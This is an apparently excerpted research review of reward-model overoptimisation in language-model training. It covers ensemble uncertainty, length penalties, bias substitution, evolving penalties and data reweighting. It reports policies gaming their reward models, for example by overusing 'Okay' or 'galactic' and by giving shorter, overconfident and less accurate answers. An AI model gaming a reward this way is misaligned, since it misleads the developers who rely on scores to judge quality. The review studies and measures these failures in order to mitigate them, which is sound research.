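Supporters of uncertainty estimates can argue that most of these failures come from poor estimates. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from more diverse ensembles, but these required pretraining several language models, which takes a great deal of compute. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models, or using a network that generates the weights of thousands of ensemble members with little compute.

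A better prior can also prevent the false confidence in the worked example. Suppose the developer believes that only one of the two features matters but does not know which. The 100 unanimous judgements leave both possibilities equally likely, because each explains the choices equally well. The length weight is either 0 or about 3.4, and repeating the same judgements cannot settle which. A pessimistic enough estimate therefore gives length no reward. Widening the original prior from a standard deviation of 1 to 10 also works here, giving a length weight of 3.9 ± 7.5. But both priors are as cautious about accuracy as about length, so a pessimistic policy would gain little from becoming more accurate without also becoming longer.

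Hahami and colleagues note that a 51% preference and a 99% preference can produce the same recorded choice, which they say harms calibration. They suggest changing the labels by asking an AI judge for its confidence and training the reward model to match it. This could improve the estimated strength of each preference, but if the judge's confidence comes from a bias toward long responses, the reward model will learn that confidence too.

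Discounting rewards for uncertainty has also reduced overoptimisation in experiments that did not show the uncertainty was accurate. The shared-network ensemble that Ahmed and colleagues tested worked well, although its members were similar in the way that Gleave and Irving blamed for their own weak results. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that ensemble members may disagree more on open-ended instructions than on summaries. They also found that probabilities based on the lowest score were too cautious, with highly confident predictions correct more often than those probabilities implied. They interpret this as a regularising effect.

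If that interpretation is right, pessimism can help without identifying particular errors, but a developer would need to compare it with simpler forms of restraint, such as a stronger KL penalty. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, disagreement among the reward models grew as the policy overoptimised, which is some evidence of a more specific benefit. However, those models learned from a gold model's labels, so the data contained no human biases for all of them to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons, reached a more negative conclusion about ensembles.

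Supporters can also cite recent results from image and video generation. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports more stable training and less exploitation of the reward model when uncertain rewards are given less influence. The reward model learns its uncertainty from ordinary comparisons, so it could still be confident about a preference that its training data never separated from quality.

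### Tests on optimised responses

Few studies from 2026 compare reward models' uncertainty with true quality on responses selected by optimisation. Afrin and Shihab did so using grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models scored them. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct one 10.0% of the time. Penalising answers on which the reward models disagreed gave 10.8%, a difference well within sampling error. Averaging the five scores was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than using a single reward model, and it reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from the penalty.

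Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter policy on the average score of three reward models. They tracked how much the reward models disagreed and how accurately the policy answered mathematics problems. They compared three versions of the policy, each first trained by DPO with a different value of β. As β increased, average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09, and their measure of overoptimisation rose from 31 to 43 and then 146. The reward models disagreed most about responses from the version with the highest β, even though those responses were closer to the reward models' training data.

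This is very weak evidence that disagreement tracks damage. Three results would fall in the expected order one time in six by chance. The measure of damage divides each reward by its starting value, which produced a gap of about −3 million at one point. The gap was also negative for most of training, which by definition is the opposite of overoptimisation.

A stronger test would be to collect responses from several stages of a policy's training, have careful judges assess them, and check whether the reward model was less certain about the ones it overrated. Such a test might need a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used two independent measures of quality to derive a guaranteed limit on how far the selected response's score can exceed its quality. When they applied it to mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores. They estimate that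 a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

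## Whether removing one unsupported preference leaves others to exploit

Developers already know about some of the errors that uncertainty estimates can miss, especially the preference for length, and can correct these directly. The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every token or character. Another is to give the reward model two output heads, train one to capture the effect of length, and use only the other to train the policy. These corrections deal only with the feature the developer chose, whereas supporters of tie training claim that it can also correct for features nobody has named.

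Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that correcting one bias in a reward model can replace it with another. Incidental features partly predict quality and correlate with each other, so changing how the reward treats one can change how much the policy uses the others.

### How a correction can move a bias

Suppose the winner in the worked example was also one unit more confident in tone. With the same prior, the model gives accuracy, length and confidence a weight of 0.29 each. If the developer removes length from the features and retrains, the weights on accuracy and confidence rise to 0.34 each. The new model relies more on tone than the old one did, although it was trained on the same comparison.

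The developer could instead subtract the length term from the trained model's score, which leaves the other two weights at 0.29. Even so, if the three features are independent in the original policy's responses and training stops at the same KL distance either way, the policy moves 22% further along each of the two remaining features. This raises accuracy as much as confidence, so it is not entirely harmful.

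Lamparth and colleagues' formal account keeps β fixed instead of the KL distance. They assume that the features are normally distributed in the original policy's responses, each with a variance of 1. Removing a length term with weight a then changes the optimised policy's average confidence by

−ρ × a / β,

where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the original policy's responses. Accuracy changes by the same formula, with its own correlation with length in place of ρ.

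When a is 0.29 and β is 0.1, the correction shortens responses by 2.9 units. If shorter responses tend to sound more confident because hedging takes words, ρ is negative. At ρ = −0.5, confidence rises by 1.5 units. If longer responses tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.5, accuracy falls by 1.5 units. Lamparth and colleagues call the result bias substitution when another incidental feature changes and true quality does not improve, and overcorrection when quality falls and no other incidental feature changes.

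This definition is broader than its name suggests because it counts any change in another feature, including a fall. A feature that is positively correlated with length falls when the developer stops rewarding length. The formula also omits the reward model's weight on confidence. Confidence would rise by 1.5 units even if the reward model ignored it, because the reward for length had been keeping it low. For fixed β, the theory therefore describes a side effect of correlated features more than a policy searching for another feature to exploit.

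### Why a fixed test set can miss it

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it includes the true quality of every response. Their proof uses one reward model, one correction and one test set, with four starting policies. The table gives the changes when β and every weight equal 1.

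| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test results are identical in all four cases because the correlations that matter are in the starting policy's responses, not in the test set. Confidence falls in the third row, although the proof would work equally well with a negative correlation.

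The theorem depends on this difference between the test set and the starting policy. If the test responses come from the starting policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the outcome by weighting each response in proportion to e^(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy mostly produces responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the four outcomes can be distinguished by measuring quality and the other incidental features in the policies trained before and after the correction. This nearly follows from the definitions. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and to know which features to track. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy with two different starting policies, and they acknowledge that this gives no information about other features.

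### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Their main experiment concerns a trained policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The reward was

reward model score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100,

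with λ at 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each setting. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

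Training without the penalty left both confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes but weaker evidence about the mechanism. The rise in confidence is small next to the fall in accuracy, and shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact. Lamparth and colleagues also set λ by hand instead of matching it to the reward model's reliance on length, so a strong penalty may have introduced a preference for short answers as well as removing the preference for long ones.

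Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, although there was reason to expect it might. In 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit users whom others had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A correlation like this makes substitution possible but does not show that it will happen.

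### When length carries useful content

A uniform length penalty removes useful detail along with the padding. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the preference data by length lowered quality in some settings. They also cite *One Bias After Another*, which found that some recent reward models had come to favour short responses after their developers curated the data against length bias. These models were worse at ranking a long correct maths solution above a short wrong one.

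A developer can subtract only part of the length term to find out what went wrong. If some partial correction gives better responses than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length carried information that the reward model needed.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, which estimates how the score varies with response length and subtracts that trend. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 on a set of general instructions. But this figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-n sampling compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original preference for longer ones.

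The effect on best-of-n sampling was mixed. A length-corrected win rate fell with two reward models and rose with two others, and accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 3.6 points with one.

In a survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases, the policy's true quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, counting retests done for the survey. Twelve others reported better responses from the policy but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true quality. Successful correction is therefore largely unproven, but the survey does not show that correction usually fails.

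### Penalties written during training

If new faults keep appearing, a developer can look for them while the policy trains. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with two additional language models. Every five training steps, a large model reads 32 recent responses, with their scores and a note of which ones training is reinforcing. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage and may add one to a list of penalties. A smaller model then checks every new response against the list, and the training reward becomes

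reward model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it any longer.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counselling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories. The table gives scores on a separate benchmark for each task.

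| Training reward | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, steps 150–200 | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. Stopping early would have avoided the decline, but the best checkpoint without penalties was still worse than the best one with them. The main judge for counselling was the same language model that had written the penalties, which could have biased the results towards the method. A different judge gave a similar gap over the last 50 steps, 4.05 to 3.59.

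In the run without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" whatever the prompt. Over 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits penalised in the other run, and the average reply showed more than four. A long list of penalties is therefore not in itself evidence that suppressing one habit produces another, since many of these habits develop together when none is penalised.

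A second experiment is more relevant to substitution. Baldo and colleagues used the discovered habits to build about 15,000 new comparisons, in which the chosen response triggered no penalties and the rejected response triggered at least one. They added these to the original set of roughly 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy on the new model's score alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy exploited mostly different habits from the first set. Training with evolving penalties again gave better results than training on the reward model alone.

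The reward model may have had these other faults before it was retrained, while the first policy exploited easier ones. The way the researchers selected the new comparisons could also have preserved them. Each chosen response had to score in the top quarter according to the original reward model, so the new data would tend to reinforce whatever else that model overrated. The researchers also retrained only once, whereas Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation shrank but did not disappear over several rounds of fresh comparisons.

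Evolving penalties act only after a fault is visible. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew just as fast with the method as without it until a penalty for that habit was added. The large model must also find a habit in responses to at least two different prompts, so a rare but serious fault could go unpenalised. Faults that look like good writing are probably even harder to catch. A reader who did not know the right answer would not notice a confident wrong one, like those in the length-penalty experiment.

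### Reweighting the comparisons

Some of the best evidence for correcting a bias at its source comes from changing how much each comparison counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, start from a trained reward model and sample many networks with slightly different weights that still fit the data well. For each training comparison they estimate its susceptibility,

−covariance(loss on a group of test pairs, loss on this comparison − average training loss).

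A negative value means giving the comparison more weight would lower the loss on the test pairs. The next step is to calculate the smallest change to the weights of all the comparisons that should move several test losses in the desired directions, then retrain on the reweighted data.

They took their test pairs from RM-Bench. They aimed for a higher loss on its easy pairs, where style favours the better response, and a lower loss on its hard pairs. The reward model had 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 74,500 comparisons. A second version set separate targets for five categories of prompt. They trained no policy, so all these results concern the reward model alone.

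| Training data | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, one target per difficulty level | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, separate targets for each category | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

On chat prompts, the first version brought accuracy on easy and hard pairs to almost the same level (65.5% and 65.9%), as one would expect if the model had stopped relying on style. Reweighting by length alone worked much less well, making the model more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones and lowering its RewardBench 2 score more.

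On safety prompts that a model ought to answer, the correction reduced accuracy on easy pairs from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 comparisons in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. The method had cut their average weight to 0.27 and given 27% of them a negative weight, which it implements by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. Restoring their weights to 1 reversed about two-thirds of the drop and preserved the gain on hard pairs.

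A correction for style had weakened the model's preference for answering legitimate requests, but the method also made it possible to find the cause and repair most of the damage. The separate targets nearly eliminated this side effect but caused a larger drop in performance on RewardBench 2. They also reversed the labels of 18% of all comparisons, up from 5%.

The weights also improved reward models of 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, raising accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 and 13.6 points, but a Llama model gained only 2.8 points. Reusing the weights avoids estimating the susceptibilities again, which took about 2,000 hours of GPU time. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure the improvement, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. A policy trained on the corrected model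 might still find some other feature to exploit.

### Intervening when the model scores

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct for five features at once without retraining the reward model: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature and, whenever the model scores a response, replace that activity with its median over a validation set. These neurons made up 1.7% of GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and under 0.1% of FsfairX, which has 7 billion parameters.

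The effect on the reward models alone was small. GRM's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 45.7% to 47.6% on hard pairs and fell by half a point on easy pairs, while FsfairX's fell slightly on hard pairs. A plain length penalty raised the two models' accuracy on hard pairs to 51.3% and 59.6%, but lowered it on easy pairs by 2.7 and 6.0 points.

Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models to label comparisons, then trained policies on those comparisons with DPO. The table gives the policies' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with and without a correction for length.

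| Policy and reward model | Raw win rate: no correction / length penalty / neurons | Length-corrected win rate: no correction / length penalty / neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 47.5 / 40.2 / 50.1 | 37.5 / 44.5 / 41.9 |
| Llama, FsfairX | 49.7 / 46.9 / 51.2 | 37.8 / 44.0 / 39.5 |
| Gemma, GRM | 57.2 / 50.0 / 56.6 | 58.8 / 61.5 / 59.2 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 58.6 / 54.6 / 60.5 | 55.3 / 61.0 / 57.8 |

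The neuron method improved seven of the eight figures. In every case, the length penalty lowered the raw win rate but gave the best length-corrected rate. Shinoda and colleagues attribute the raw losses to penalising long responses more than necessary. Some of the loss may come from the judge, since a language model biased towards long answers would give shorter ones lower scores. The neuron method avoids most of this trade-off, partly because it changes less. It handles only the features its designers listed.

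These policies also provide a small independent test of substitution. When Gemma learned from GRM's labels with a length penalty, its responses contained fewer paragraphs and less bold text, as the formula predicts for features that increase with length. But the average number of exclamation marks per response rose from 0.50 to 0.66. The average was 0.49 with the neuron method, and the length penalty made no difference with FsfairX. An increase of one exclamation mark in every six responses could be chance. If it is real, it is the opposite of what the labels suggested. In the preference data that the researchers analysed, the penalty reduced how often the chosen response had more exclamation marks than the rejected one, from 68% to 59%.
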